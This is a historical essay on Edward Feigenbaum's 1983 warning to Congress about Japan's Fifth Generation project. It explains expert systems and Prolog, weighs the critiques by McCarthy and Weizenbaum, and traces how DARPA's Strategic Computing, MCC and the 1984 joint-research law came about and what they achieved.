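# Edward Feigenbaum's 1983 warning to Congress about Japan's Fifth Generation computer project

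## What was Japan's Fifth Generation project?

In 1983 Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford University, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that reasoning machines were inevitable and that Japan could overtake the United States in building them. He was referring to the Fifth Generation project, a national research programme that Japan launched in 1982 to build parallel computers (which use many processors to work on one problem at the same time) that reason with stored knowledge. People remember the warning as a forecast because Feigenbaum named a technology, a country and a decade, the 1990s, so anyone can now check it against events.

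Feigenbaum led one of the main groups that had pioneered a kind of program called the expert system, and he had many contacts among the Japanese researchers, as the computer scientist John McCarthy noted in his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983). In the book McCarthy was reviewing, Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck had just made the same case that Feigenbaum made to Congress.

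### Expert systems

An expert system gives specialist advice by applying rules that its makers have written down from human experts. It has two parts: a store of facts and rules, the knowledge base, and a general program that applies them, the inference engine. Feigenbaum's project at Stanford produced two of the best known, Dendral, which identified unknown organic molecules, and Mycin, which diagnosed infections. A rule in the style of Mycin looks like this:

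> IF the bacterium is Gram-negative (it does not hold a standard violet stain), AND it is rod-shaped, AND it grows only without oxygen, THEN it is probably *Bacteroides*.

The engine can use the rule in either direction. When it has the three findings, it adds the conclusion to its stored facts. To answer the question "Is this *Bacteroides*?", it works backwards. It finds the rule, checks whether the three findings are on record, and prompts the doctor for any that are missing. Afterwards it can display the rules it used, so the doctor can see the reasoning and disagree with it.

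By 1983, McCarthy said, such programs were starting to produce results "that companies will pay money for". They could do this without general intelligence, by covering one narrow subject in which specialists were scarce and expensive. A small team could get a first version running quickly because they could change the program's advice by adding or editing a rule, without altering the rest of the program. The slow part was getting the rules from the experts, who had little time to spare.

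Feigenbaum concluded from this work that a program's power comes far more from the knowledge in it than from a clever reasoning method. On that view, computers should be able to hold very large amounts of knowledge and process it quickly. The Japanese planners wanted such computers too, and they had a particular way of writing the knowledge down.

### Logic programming and LIPS

In logic programming, the programmer writes logical statements and the computer derives answers from them. The best-known language of this kind is Prolog, which Alain Colmerauer's group in Marseille created in the early 1970s, in close contact with the logician Robert Kowalski. Here is a complete Prolog program:

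```
parent(aiko, ben).
parent(ben, chie).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

The first two lines are facts: Aiko is a parent of Ben, and Ben is a parent of Chie. The third is a rule: X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. If a user types `grandparent(aiko, Who)`, the computer answers `Who = chie`, although no line states that Aiko is Chie's grandparent. It matches the question to the left side of the rule and sets X to Aiko. It then looks for a child of Aiko and finds Ben, and looks for a child of Ben and finds Chie. If one of these choices had failed, it would have gone back and tried the next.

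The rule has the same if-then form as the medical one above, and this was much of the attraction. Apt points out in *The Logic Programming Paradigm and Prolog* that the same lines can serve as both a program and a statement of knowledge. He adds that programs that simply state the problem often run inefficiently, and that a programmer who wants speed has to understand how the underlying system executes them. One solution is to build machines whose basic operation is deduction, as arithmetic is for an ordinary computer.

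The speed of such machines is measured in logical inferences per second, or LIPS. One inference is one syllogism, such as the step from "Aiko is a parent of Ben, and Ben is a parent of Chie" to "Aiko is a grandparent of Chie". The planners' document, JIPDEC's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers* (1981), equated one inference with 100 to 1,000 ordinary machine instructions and put the computers of the day at roughly 10,000 to 100,000 LIPS. The unit measures only how fast a machine deduces, so a computer with a very high score could still lack any useful knowledge to deduce from.

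### The Japanese plan

The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) planned and funded the project. In 1979 the Japan Information Processing Development Center (JIPDEC), a non-profit body that worked with MITI, set up a committee under Tohru Moto-oka of the University of Tokyo to spend two years working out what sort of computer the 1990s would need. Its members included professors, government scientists, managers from Hitachi, Fujitsu, Toshiba and other manufacturers, and a bank manager. The committee presented its findings to foreign researchers in the keynote speech at a conference in Tokyo, which JIPDEC (1982) dates to 19–22 October 1981. The speech opens the conference proceedings, *Fifth Generation Computer Systems*, edited by Moto-oka.

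The name came from the usual way of numbering computer generations by their components: vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits, and then very large-scale integrated circuits. The fifth generation was to differ in function as well as components. It was meant for knowledge-based computing, also called "knowledge information processing" in texts of the time, which means drawing conclusions from stored facts and rules.

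MITI's reasons for the project were partly social. JIPDEC listed low productivity in farming, fishing, distribution and office work, an ageing population, and a shortage of domestic energy. Japan produced about 15 per cent of its own energy and 0.3 per cent of its oil. Educated people were the one resource it had plenty of, and the committee wanted industries that ran on knowledge. The other reason was national standing. The committee wrote that Japan had mostly followed other countries in computing and should now set "goals of leadership and creativity". It also expected the project to give Japan bargaining power.

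The committee also gave three reasons why artificial intelligence had stayed in the laboratory: researchers lost interest once they had solved a problem in principle, existing computers were built for arithmetic, and entering data and programs took a great deal of labour. It judged the weakness of the machines the most harmful, and the project rested mainly on that judgment. This is in some tension with Feigenbaum's lesson that knowledge is what counts, because a faster machine helps only once somebody has supplied the knowledge.

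MITI started the project in 1982. The ministry and the computer companies founded the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo to run it, with Kazuhiro Fuchi as director of its research centre. Fuchi came from the government's Electrotechnical Laboratory and had chaired the committee's group on basic theory. According to McCarthy, Fuchi borrowed about 40 engineers and computer scientists from the leading computer companies, all under 35, for three years each. McCarthy thought this was as innovative as one could ask of a research organisation, but he pointed out that 40 people were a tiny part of Japan's computer effort. The number was to grow in later phases.

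The schedule ran for ten years in three phases:

- **Three years of groundwork.** Researchers would settle the core programming language, starting from Prolog, and build tools for themselves, including personal computers that ran it.
- **Four years of subsystems.** They would build small prototypes of the main parts and cut the candidate machine designs from six to three.
- **Three years of assembly.** They would join hardware and software into a working prototype. The 1981 report gave 1990 as the target year.

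The finished system was to have three main parts: one to solve problems and draw inferences, one to manage the knowledge base, and one to communicate with people through speech, pictures and ordinary language. The committee's target for the first part was 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences per second (LIPS), between a thousand and a hundred thousand times the speed of existing machines. Better chips would supply some of the gain, but the rest had to come from parallel processing, and the plans included a machine with 1,000 to 10,000 processors.

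The committee wanted to build the logic programming machine around dataflow, a parallel design in which each operation runs as soon as its inputs are ready. It admitted that the theory for combining dataflow with logic programming was still incomplete, and it put off setting precise targets until the middle of the project.

For what the machines would do with this speed, JIPDEC gave the following targets.

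| Ability | Midway target | Final target |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 5,000 words | 100,000 words in several languages, 90 per cent accurate with people correcting the rest, at 30 per cent or less of the cost of human translators |
| Answering questions in specialist fields | 2,000 words and 1,000 rules | At least 5,000 words and 10,000 rules |
| Taking dictation | Simple sentences, with a vocabulary of hundreds to thousands of words | About 10,000 words, with automatic correction of errors |
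| Recognising who is speaking | 50 to 60 people | Several hundred people |
| Storing and finding pictures | About 10,000 | About 100,000, each found in a tenth of a second on average |
| Playing the board game Go | About amateur 10 kyu, a casual player | About amateur first dan, a strong club player |

Much of this list concerns language. Written Japanese was awkward for computers, and the committee wanted office machines that handled it naturally. It also hoped that automatic translation would reduce misunderstanding between countries. Prolog suited these goals because Colmerauer had developed it for processing human language. In *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems*, Fuchi (1987) called logic programming "extremely well suited" to that work.

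McCarthy complained that "knowledge information processing" was a vague term that committed nobody to any specific performance. That is a little unfair, since the plan's targets in this table, such as vocabulary, speed and strength at Go, can be tested. But he was right about the larger promises. The committee also wrote that the machines would learn, associate and infer as people do, and that their intelligence would approach a human being's, but it offered no test for these claims.

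### The budget

The announced cost that circulated in the United States was $500 million. *Supercomputers*, a May 1984 news report in Physics Today, gave that figure for the whole venture without separating MITI's money from the companies'. Later accounts often give about ¥57 billion, or $320 million, which is what the project had actually spent by its end.

Neither sum is enormous, since $500 million over ten years is $50 million a year. According to the same article, the US government requested $350 million for computer research and training across all its agencies for fiscal year 1985 alone.

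### The other Japanese project

Japan was also running a second computer programme, the National Superspeed Computer project, which Physics Today priced at $100 million. Americans often spoke of the two as one, although a country could lead in one field without leading in the other. The second project aimed to build a supercomputer for the very fast arithmetic used in weather forecasting and aircraft design. It was to run 100 to 1,000 times faster than the leading American machines, such as the Cray-1, before the end of the decade. Engineers measure such computers in flops, or floating-point operations per second, which count arithmetic operations rather than inferences.

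The two projects were easy to confuse because MITI backed both and the same six companies (Fujitsu, Hitachi, Nippon Electric, Mitsubishi, Toshiba and Oki) took part in each. The Fifth Generation plan also included a fast numerical machine among its 26 research themes. Physics Today listed the projects separately but still confused them. It reported that Feigenbaum had warned about "a new breed of supercomputers", and it assigned to the Fifth Generation project high-speed components, such as superconducting switches called Josephson junctions, that JIPDEC had explicitly left to another project.

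Confusing the two projects affected how the Japanese threat looked. By the spring of 1984, Fujitsu and Hitachi had each delivered a new supercomputer to a Japanese university. Neither machine formally belonged to the superspeed project, let alone to the Fifth Generation. They were good evidence that Japanese firms could build fast arithmetic hardware, but not that they could build machines that reason. An American who had merged the projects could easily take the supercomputers as evidence of both abilities.

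### Why Americans took the plan seriously

MITI's ten-year plan, which began with 40 engineers, may have attracted notice largely because it came from Japan. Japan had overtaken the United States in car production, and its companies had succeeded in consumer electronics and then in memory chips, which brought the competition into the computer industry. Many observers credited MITI with guiding these successes, as it had earlier guided steel. Meanwhile, American industrial productivity had stagnated. Even McCarthy, who was sceptical of the alarm, opened his review by stating that Japan had replaced the Soviet Union as the world's second industrial power.

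So when MITI chose computers as its next target, Americans had recent reasons to believe it would succeed, though those reasons may not have fully applied to the Fifth Generation project. In cars, televisions and memory chips, Japanese firms had learned to make existing products better or more cheaply. The project's engineers had to invent something, and MITI had chosen the project partly because Japan had not done much of that in computing. Even the starting ideas came from abroad: logic programming from Marseille and London, and dataflow from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. McCarthy reported that some Japanese university scientists thought the project still looked too much to the West for its science.

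## What did Feigenbaum tell Congress, and how good was his argument?

Feigenbaum testified at hearings held by two subcommittees of the House Committee on Science and Technology on 29 and 30 June 1983. His testimony takes up 28 of the 476 pages in the printed record, *Japanese technological advances and possible United States responses using research joint ventures* (1984). As the title suggests, the hearings were about more than artificial intelligence. Research joint ventures were one possible American response to Japan's advances, but American antitrust law made it risky for rival companies to do research together, while the Japanese government encouraged it.

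### The testimony

"The era of reasoning machines is inevitable," Feigenbaum told the members, in the lines that historians quote. "It is the manifest destiny of computing." "Manifest destiny" was a nineteenth-century slogan for the belief that the United States was bound to expand across North America, so the phrase made reasoning machines sound both certain and American. The forecast is hard to test because it has no date. It also gave Congress no reason to act quickly, so Feigenbaum's case for urgency had to rest on Japan.

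Feigenbaum recommended DARPA as one of the institutions that could answer the Japanese challenge. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, had long been the main funder of American work on artificial intelligence. He even compared it to MITI, which was high praise in 1983.

How well the comparison holds depends on which period of MITI's history he had in mind. Allan Mendelowitz (1983) of the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, described the ministry's methods to the same subcommittees on 29 June in *Japanese Industrial Policy*. He said that in the decades after the war, the Japanese government had steered industry by rationing foreign currency and bank credit and by restricting imports. By 1983 it had lost many of these powers. It now paid in full for several computing projects in which companies developed new technology, and MITI could exempt joint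 work from the anti-monopoly law.

The MITI of 1983 did resemble DARPA somewhat, since both paid others to do risky research. But steel and the other successes that had made the ministry famous came from the earlier period. Mendelowitz also called any assessment of the policy's contribution to Japan's success "at best difficult", and some of his examples weakened the case for crediting MITI. The government-backed YS-11 airliner had been a technical success but a commercial failure, and the robot industry had developed with little or no official help until the late 1970s.

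### The argument of the book

The book, *The Fifth Generation*, came out at about the time of the hearings. COMPUTE! (1983) mentioned it as a recent publication in July. Feigenbaum and McCorduck (1984) set out the main argument in *The fifth generation*, an article they adapted from the book for Creative Computing magazine.

They argued that nations had grown rich on land, labour and capital, but would in future grow rich on knowledge. They took this idea partly from the sociologist Daniel Bell's account of "postindustrial society". Japan had an educated population and few natural resources, so it had a strong reason to make this change first, and intelligent machines were the means. They compared ordinary computers to bicycles and artificial intelligence to the car in 1890. Existing AI programs were built by hand, like the first horseless carriages, and the Japanese planned to mass-produce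 them, as Henry Ford had done with cars.

Without the rhetoric, the case comes down to four claims that a reader could later check against events:

1. Knowledge-based computing will dominate the computer industry by the 1990s. Feigenbaum told Congress that reasoning machines were inevitable, but the date comes from the book.
2. Japan will largely succeed in building such machines. This comes from the book. The authors called the project a "national gamble" but thought its odds better than they looked.
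3. The country that leads in this technology will gain economic power over the rest. This also comes from the book. The authors expected Japan to have an "unequivocal advantage over the rest of the world", perhaps by the middle of the 1990s.
4. The United States will fall behind unless it makes a coordinated effort of its own. Feigenbaum pressed this on Congress when he recommended DARPA, and the book argues it at length.

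Feigenbaum and his co-author were less definite about what the effort should be. In the article they urged the country to begin "at once", and asked only that its plan show qualities such as optimism, pragmatism and audacity. They thought DARPA was spending too little on artificial intelligence, according to *Fifth Generation*, Schlossstein's (1983) review for the Dallas Morning News. In a revised edition of the book, they called Strategic Computing, DARPA's new programme of about $1 billion for advanced computers and machine intelligence, an especially suitable response. They were not campaigning for tariffs, and the columnist in COMPUTE! called the book "more a call to arms" than a scare story meant to put up trade barriers.

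### What Feigenbaum knew and what he stood to gain

Few Americans were better placed than Feigenbaum to judge the subject. He had worked on expert systems and spent time in Japan. The Online Archive of California's *Guide to the Edward A. Feigenbaum Papers SC0340* lists his report on a trip that the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science sponsored from August to October 1979. He and McCorduck also visited ICOT in August 1982, less than four months after it opened. He assessed the project again with Howard Shrobe in *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* (1993).

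Feigenbaum and McCorduck included unflattering details in their account of ICOT. Forty researchers shared one room with a couple of Apple IIs, two or three minicomputers and four terminals connected to a larger machine elsewhere. A minority of the researchers came from companies that expected the project to embarrass Japan internationally and had lent staff only under pressure from MITI. The hardware team offered Fuchi a two-year schedule for the first prototype, which they already thought was reckless. He lost his temper and pressed them to do it in eighteen months with looser quality control.

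The authors took all this as a sign of Fuchi's daring, though it could also be read as a sign of trouble. DARPA officials who also went to Japan came back much less impressed. Much of the case for Japanese success rested on Fuchi's force of will and on national character, for which the authors cited newspaper circulation, educational television and school results. That is decent evidence that the Japanese would try hard, but weak evidence that they would succeed at something nobody had done before, and in 1982 the project had no results to judge. The authors also expected more money than the project received. They put the government's share at about $450 million and thought companies would match or even double it, which implies a total of at least $900 million, nearly three times what the project eventually spent.

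Feigenbaum also had interests of his own. In *Edward Feigenbaum's Personal Comments on the Collection*, his notes on his archived papers, he recalled having "many contracts with DARPA". The archive holds proposals to the agency from as early as 1974, and by the late 1980s he was typically asking it for one to two million dollars a year. He had also helped start two companies, IntelliGenetics (later IntelliCorp) and Teknowledge, in the field of software that he predicted would become dominant.

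When Feigenbaum recommended DARPA to Congress, he was recommending the agency that funded his own research. His laboratory did benefit, since from about 1984 it ran a large parallel computing project as part of Strategic Computing. This does not show that he was insincere, because someone who believed that reasoning machines were coming might well start companies to sell them and ask the government to pay for more research. But members of Congress had good reason to want a second opinion from someone who knew the field equally well.

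### Could Japan do it?

John McCarthy could have given Congress a more skeptical opinion. He was a founder of artificial intelligence research, worked at Stanford as Feigenbaum did, and had visited ICOT. Researchers like him stood to gain funding from alarm about Japan, which makes his doubts more credible.

In *The Fifth Generation*, a review written in 1983 for Reason magazine, McCarthy (1984) called building parallel computers for logic programming "a straightforward engineering task" and had little doubt that the Japanese would manage it. He was much less sure that they could make the intelligent use of knowledge central to computing within ten years. Some of what this required, such as common-sense reasoning, depended on "fundamental scientific discoveries that cannot be scheduled in advance".

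He used "common sense" to mean the ordinary knowledge people use without noticing. A program like Mycin could connect laboratory findings with a bacterium, but its rules did not include the fact that a dead patient needs no antibiotics. People know a vast number of such things, and in 1983 nobody had a good way to write them all down or to make a machine reason with them.

McCarthy's speciality was common sense, so he asked at ICOT who was working on it. He reported in his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* that the answer was "no-one", and added that the problem probably did not suit people on loan from computer companies for three years. This is the most damaging evidence in any of the reviews, because it concerns what the project was doing at the time and not what somebody thought it might achieve. McCarthy asked only one question on one visit, early in a ten-year programme, and ICOT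 could have taken up the subject later. Still, the planners had promised machines that would infer as people do, and nobody had started work on common sense, which is central to that.

Feigenbaum had two possible answers. He could have pointed out that expert systems were already earning money without common sense, so knowledge-based computing could spread from one narrow field to the next. But the book had promised much more than a collection of narrow programs. It predicted that Japanese computers would converse in ordinary language, which constantly requires common sense.

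The more interesting answer is Feigenbaum's own lesson from expert systems, that knowledge matters most. In his notes he called this the "knowledge principle". If he was right, common sense may require only a huge store of facts, not a scientific discovery, and people can schedule the work of collecting facts. Nobody could settle the matter in 1983. But this answer would have been an odd defence of the Japanese plan, because the planners had put machine power first.

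Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT and a long-standing critic of his own field, was harsher. In October 1983, he wrote in The New York Review of Books that he expected "some remarkable hardware" from Japan but nothing radically ahead of American designs. He thought the project had very little chance of anything like full success if words like "reason" and "understanding" kept their usual meanings.

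Weizenbaum's best evidence was an earlier forecast. In 1958 the artificial intelligence pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, Feigenbaum's doctoral supervisor, had written that machines could already think, learn and create, and that "in the visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. Twenty-five years later, machines still could not match that range, which was a good reason to distrust a new promise with a ten-year deadline. Weizenbaum also called the ambition absurd, but a missed deadline is not evidence of that.

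### Would the leader take everything?

Even if Japan had built the machines on time, the United States would not necessarily have lost. Feigenbaum and McCorduck argued that a country that waits falls behind faster in information technology than in other industries, because the technology halves in price and doubles in power about every two years. They also thought that even partial success would give Japan "distant leadership" in the world's information business. According to Schlossstein, they went further in the book, arguing that the project's spin-offs in telecommunications, robotics and defence would be enormous even if it failed.

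This was a sensible point to make to a government deciding whether to spend money, because the case for acting did not depend on ICOT meeting its targets. But it also made the forecast much harder to refute, because if Japan would gain from success, partial success or failure, no result of the project could have counted against the warning.

The argument also assumes that the gains would stay in Japan, but the project's own history suggests otherwise. Logic programming had spread from France and Britain to Tokyo within about ten years, and American companies might have used Japanese results in the same way. A lead can still be worth a lot, since the first firms to sell a product may keep their customers, but the authors needed to show that this would happen with knowledge-based computing. Instead they wrote that they could not imagine the full consequences of such machines, which is hard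 to reconcile with their confidence about who would benefit.

McCarthy also objected to the tone. He mocked the "apocalyptic language" of people who wrote as though only one country's computer industry could survive. He was blunter in the notes he kept with his draft, where he wrote, "It isn't a struggle to the death," and joked that journalists like to hold a reader's attention by threatening him with death.

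The authors could fairly have pointed to a milder passage in their article, where they wrote that they had "resisted calling this a crisis" and preferred to see a chance for Americans to join Japan and other countries in an adventure. But they also wrote there that Japan's survival as a nation was at stake, and Weizenbaum quoted a phrase from the book about "the end, the wimpish end, of the American century".

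The claim could become exaggerated as other people repeated it. Schlossstein, who had worked in Japan for a Wall Street firm and recommended the book warmly, told his readers that Japan already led in artificial intelligence. The authors had warned that Japan might take the lead, and they credited the United States with pioneering the technology.

### Did the United States need a national plan?

The reviewers disagreed about what the book recommended. Weizenbaum wrote that it called for a project on the scale of the moon landings. McCarthy thought it "properly cautious" about what kind of project to have. The two readings are compatible if Weizenbaum meant the size of the effort and McCarthy meant how to run it, since a government can spend as much as it did on the moon landings without setting a similar timetable.

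McCarthy feared the timetable. He argued that the Apollo programme worked because its planners could see the whole route and cut everything that did not serve it. He thought doing the same in artificial intelligence would be disastrous, since nobody could tell which research would turn out to matter. He added that modern integrated circuits came from an approach that the government had declined to support in 1960. He also warned that if one group had to write a single plan for the whole industry, the group with the best political skills might win.

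He wanted researchers to propose their own goals and funders to choose among the proposals. He welcomed the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium that US firms had formed in January 1983, because until recently nearly all the money for basic computer research had come from the federal government. He also worried that the hope of quick applications was already drawing too many students away from basic research. An alarm about Japan could easily make that worse.

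This criticism weakens Feigenbaum's advice to Congress less than it weakens the book's grander language. DARPA had for years supported artificial intelligence through contracts with separate research groups, including his own, so more funding did not have to mean a single national timetable. McCarthy's objection is a stronger argument against copying the Japanese project, which had a ten-year schedule and chose logic programming early.

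Weizenbaum wanted to know what an American project would be for. Apart from the loss of a market, he found only military reasons in the book, although the authors had promised others. That is a little unfair, because the market was their main argument. His case was stronger on where the money would lead. The authors quoted a Pentagon official who said the department would fund an American Fifth Generation project if they could think of "a good defense application".

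## Did the warning change what the United States did?

It is hard to credit Feigenbaum's testimony with the large DARPA computing programme that became Strategic Computing. When he recommended the agency to Congress in June 1983, it had already been preparing the programme for more than a year. Its director, Robert Cooper, testified at the same hearings.

Feigenbaum's testimony was one of three things that could have prompted the government to act. The others were the Japanese project itself, which foreign researchers had known about since October 1981, and his book, which reached a much wider public than a committee hearing. Most of the evidence for separating their effects comes from *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and that Roland completed after the agency withdrew its funding.

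### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1981 | Japan presents its plan in Tokyo |
| Early 1982 | American computer companies meet to discuss joint research |
| September 1982 | DARPA's Robert Kahn proposes a programme costing $648 million to $730 million |
| January 1983 | The companies form MCC |
| April 1983 | A House aide urges DARPA to ask for more money |
| May 1983 | Kahn finishes a second draft, with a first phase costing $689 million |
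| **29–30 June 1983** | **The House hearings at which Feigenbaum testifies; the book comes out at about the same time** |
| 28 October 1983 | DARPA issues its Strategic Computing plan |
| 8 December 1983 | President Reagan signs the appropriation that funds it |
| 1984 | Congress reduces the antitrust risk of joint research |

Kahn already wanted more money for computer research when he took over DARPA's computing office in 1979, two years before Japan announced its project. The agency had cut that funding in the mid-1970s, and he thought that chips, parallel computers and artificial intelligence were all ready for rapid progress. He took the idea to Cooper in the autumn of 1981, just as Japan was making its announcement.

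Japan was nevertheless Kahn's main argument from the first written version, the proposal of September 1982. He wrote that the Japanese intended to spend five times as much as the United States on general-purpose AI technology, and he called artificial intelligence "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field".

Feigenbaum could have influenced this proposal privately, since DARPA funded his research and he had visited ICOT only weeks before Kahn wrote it. But Roland and Shiman do not report that he was involved, and Kahn could have learned about Japan's plan without him because it was already public.

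The sums also suggest that the testimony made little difference. In April 1983 Cooper was asking Congress for $50 million to start the programme. The October plan, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), still put the first year at $50 million and the first five years at about $600 million. If Feigenbaum had frightened Congress into spending more, these figures should have risen. He may have helped to protect the money from cuts, but these figures would not show that.

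The purpose of the programme changed during 1983. Kahn wanted to pay for research and see what came of it. Cooper thought Congress would want to know what it was buying, and he pressed Kahn for military uses. In Kahn's May draft, the Soviet Union replaced Japan as the main rival. The final plan promised a self-driving reconnaissance vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders plan battles. The plan's executive summary does not mention Japan, although its subtitle, "New-Generation Computing Technology", closely resembles ICOT's full name.

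### Was Congress alarmed by Feigenbaum?

The case for Feigenbaum's influence rests mainly on how Congress reacted. Roland and Shiman argue that its members worried more about the Fifth Generation project than the Reagan administration or computer scientists did, and they attribute much of that worry to Feigenbaum's book. They write that Congress took him for a prophet, even though computer scientists derided him as "chicken little".

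Their main example is Anthony Battista, a senior aide on the House Armed Services Committee. Battista told Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to "the Japanese threat" and should ask for "a substantially higher" sum than $50 million. But he said this in April 1983, more than two months before Feigenbaum testified and probably before the book was on sale. Because of what Japan had done to American car makers and was starting to do to chip makers, he already expected the same to happen in computers.

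Members of the committee that heard Feigenbaum had also been worried for some time. In June 1982 one of its subcommittees warned that America's main trading partners had active programmes to strengthen their information industries, and complained that the federal government had no coordinated policy. Representative George Brown reprinted the warning on 6 January 1983 when he introduced a bill for a federal institute on information policy. Don Fuqua, who chaired the full committee, co-sponsored the bill. Brown's remarks appear in the Congressional Record on the same pages as *Introduction of the Defense Industrial Base Revitalization Act H.R. 13* (1983).

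This leaves the book a smaller but plausible role. Feigenbaum and McCorduck gave members who were anxious about cars and memory chips a reason they had lacked to think about artificial intelligence. The book had been out for about half a year when Congress approved the money in December. But Strategic Computing was a tiny item in a defence appropriation passed during Reagan's military build-up, so the vote is poor evidence of why anyone supported the programme.

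### Did DARPA believe in the threat?

Cooper and Kahn went to Japan to see for themselves. According to Roland and Shiman, they came back convinced that the Japanese were far behind the United States and had taken the wrong technical path. Cooper thought the project was mainly an attempt to get computers to translate, because the language barrier put Japan at a constant disadvantage.

He used the threat anyway, and admitted to doing so "unabashedly" in private conversations with members of Congress. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he recalled. He said he had gone to Japan specifically to collect material for the argument.

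Cooper said this in a 1994 interview, after the Japanese project had ended, when it was easy to claim he had never been worried. Kahn's 1982 proposal suggests that Kahn took the competition seriously, and Richard DeLauer, Cooper's superior at the Pentagon, was particularly concerned about the Fifth Generation. Still, one reason to trust Cooper's account is that it reflects badly on him, since it amounts to saying that he persuaded Congress of a danger he did not believe in.

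Paul Losleben, a DARPA programme manager, disagreed with colleagues who played down the Japanese influence. Without the Fifth Generation project, he said, Strategic Computing "would never have happened". This is compatible with Cooper's story, since Cooper may have needed the Japanese threat to argue for hundreds of millions of dollars in new money even though he considered it weak.

The Japanese project therefore seems to have mattered a good deal, mostly as a selling point for Cooper's programme, and the book probably made the programme easier to sell. The testimony looks like the least important of the three, because Cooper had been presenting the programme to Congress since April and the agency Feigenbaum was recommending already had a draft plan.

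### Britain's answer, and the one Reagan's adviser refused

Japan's announcement alone persuaded Britain to respond directly. A British delegation attended the Tokyo conference in October 1981, and in 1982 the government set up a committee under John Alvey of British Telecom to recommend a reply. The government approved the Alvey Programme in spring 1983, before Feigenbaum testified. The programme paid for joint work by companies and universities on chips, software engineering and artificial intelligence, including knowledge-based systems. Physics Today put its cost at about $530 million over five years, half from government and half from industry.

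The United States did not adopt a civilian programme of this kind. George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, told Congress that the government would maintain a climate in which American supercomputer companies could stay ahead, but he rejected a "crash" programme or a new Manhattan Project. He wanted to leave companies to their "own choice and judgment about the technologies and markets for advanced computers". Keyworth was talking about machines built for fast arithmetic, but his objection to government direction applied equally to machines that reason.

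In August 1983 Cooper announced at a conference in Los Alamos that DARPA would spend at least $500 million on advanced computing over five years. DeLauer interrupted to say that the field probably needed $3 billion. The administration could accept a large DARPA programme more easily than a civilian one because it was already raising military spending and could count the programme as part of the increase. Feigenbaum got more money for the agency he had recommended, but not the national plan that he and McCorduck had called for in their book.

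### Joint research by companies

American companies had started to organise before the book or the hearings. The Japanese plan alarmed Michael Dertouzos, director of the computer science laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and he wrote to the presidents of computer companies. "I got on the horn and started screaming," he recalled. Partly in response, William Norris, the chairman of Control Data Corporation, invited eighteen industry leaders to a meeting in Orlando, Florida, early in 1982, which led to MCC.

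According to Roland and Shiman, a company paid $150,000 (later $1 million) to join MCC and then chose which research programmes to support. MCC owned any patents, but for three years it licensed them only to the companies that had paid for the work. Nineteen companies had joined when it opened in September 1983. Many founding members were wary of government money because of the red tape, so MCC was not much like the government-led efforts that people associated with MITI.

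Antitrust law was a problem for such ventures, because a company that won a private suit over its rivals' joint research could normally collect three times its losses. IBM and AT&T, which had both recently been through long antitrust cases, declined to join MCC.

The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 reduced the danger. Joint research ventures that notified the government of their plans would owe only the actual loss, $10 million in this example. The law also required courts to weigh a venture's benefits to competition against its harms before ruling it illegal. Companies that used a research agreement to fix prices, for instance, would still be breaking the antitrust laws.

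The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 is the most plausible result of the June 1983 hearings, which were about research joint ventures. But Feigenbaum was one of many witnesses, and encouraging joint research had wide support. Even Keyworth, who opposed a crash programme, backed legislation to do so, since it required no federal money and let companies choose the technology. More than 173 consortia registered under the act between 1984 and 1991.

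Members joined and left MCC, and it spent about $300 million in its first eight years without giving American companies a decisive lead in anything. Its members decided to close it in 2000. Its best-known project was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984 to write down the common-sense knowledge that programs lacked. McCarthy had found nobody doing this work at ICOT. Cyc moved to a separate company in the mid-1990s.

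### What Strategic Computing bought

DARPA's accounts show that it spent just over $1 billion on Strategic Computing in the budget years 1983 to 1993. That is about three times what the Fifth Generation project cost, although the American programme covered more, including chip manufacture and military vehicles. Strategic Computing raised DARPA's annual budget for artificial intelligence from $14 million to $44 million.

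The plan arranged the work in layers. Better chips would make parallel computers possible, those computers would run more capable AI programs, and the programs would run the three military systems. DARPA meant to advance all the layers together, but this required engineers to start designing the military systems before anyone had invented the parts they were supposed to contain. Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme produced some remarkable components but never the general machine intelligence it had promised, because the parts did not connect.

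Expert systems were meant to support all three military systems. At the time, a large expert system held about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 rules a second. DARPA wanted systems that held 30,000 rules and applied 12,000 a second. It also wanted a general tool for any field, so that a team building a new expert system would only have to add the knowledge.

DARPA received fifty proposals for this work in 1984 and funded seven. Two of the contracts were for the general tool, and they went to the companies Feigenbaum had helped start. Teknowledge received about $1.8 million and IntelliCorp $1.3 million, with more to follow. A third contract went to Stanford. Ronald Ohlander, the official in charge, had initially picked only Teknowledge to build the tool, and added IntelliCorp when a senior colleague insisted on a second contractor. Feigenbaum had advised IntelliCorp to apply.

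Teknowledge delivered its tool late and with fewer features than promised. IntelliCorp improved its existing commercial product but could not combine all the planned abilities in one program. Jack Schwartz, a mathematician who took charge of DARPA's computing office in 1987, had argued that expert systems succeeded through clever programming for narrow tasks and that the field had found no general principles behind them. He told both companies that their tools would get no further support once their current funding ended.

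The military systems did best where the task was narrow. DARPA wanted the autonomous vehicle to cross 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, navigating by computer vision. The technology did not come close to that, and DARPA cancelled the vehicle. According to a later Good Science Project history of the three systems, the Army had never seen much need for one. The pilot's assistant was more promising, but in a 1988 demonstration it needed three hours of computing for a half-hour simulated flight. The Air Force never put it into service.

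The naval planning software did enter service. Developers installed it at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Pearl Harbor, fed it the same data the commanders were getting, and changed it when officers complained. By 1987 it could do in as little as 90 minutes some planning that had taken 15 hours. A later program, DART, helped plan the movement of supplies in the 1991 Gulf War. Roland and Shiman repeat a claim that DART's contribution alone justified all the programme's spending on artificial intelligence, but they give no calculation to support it.

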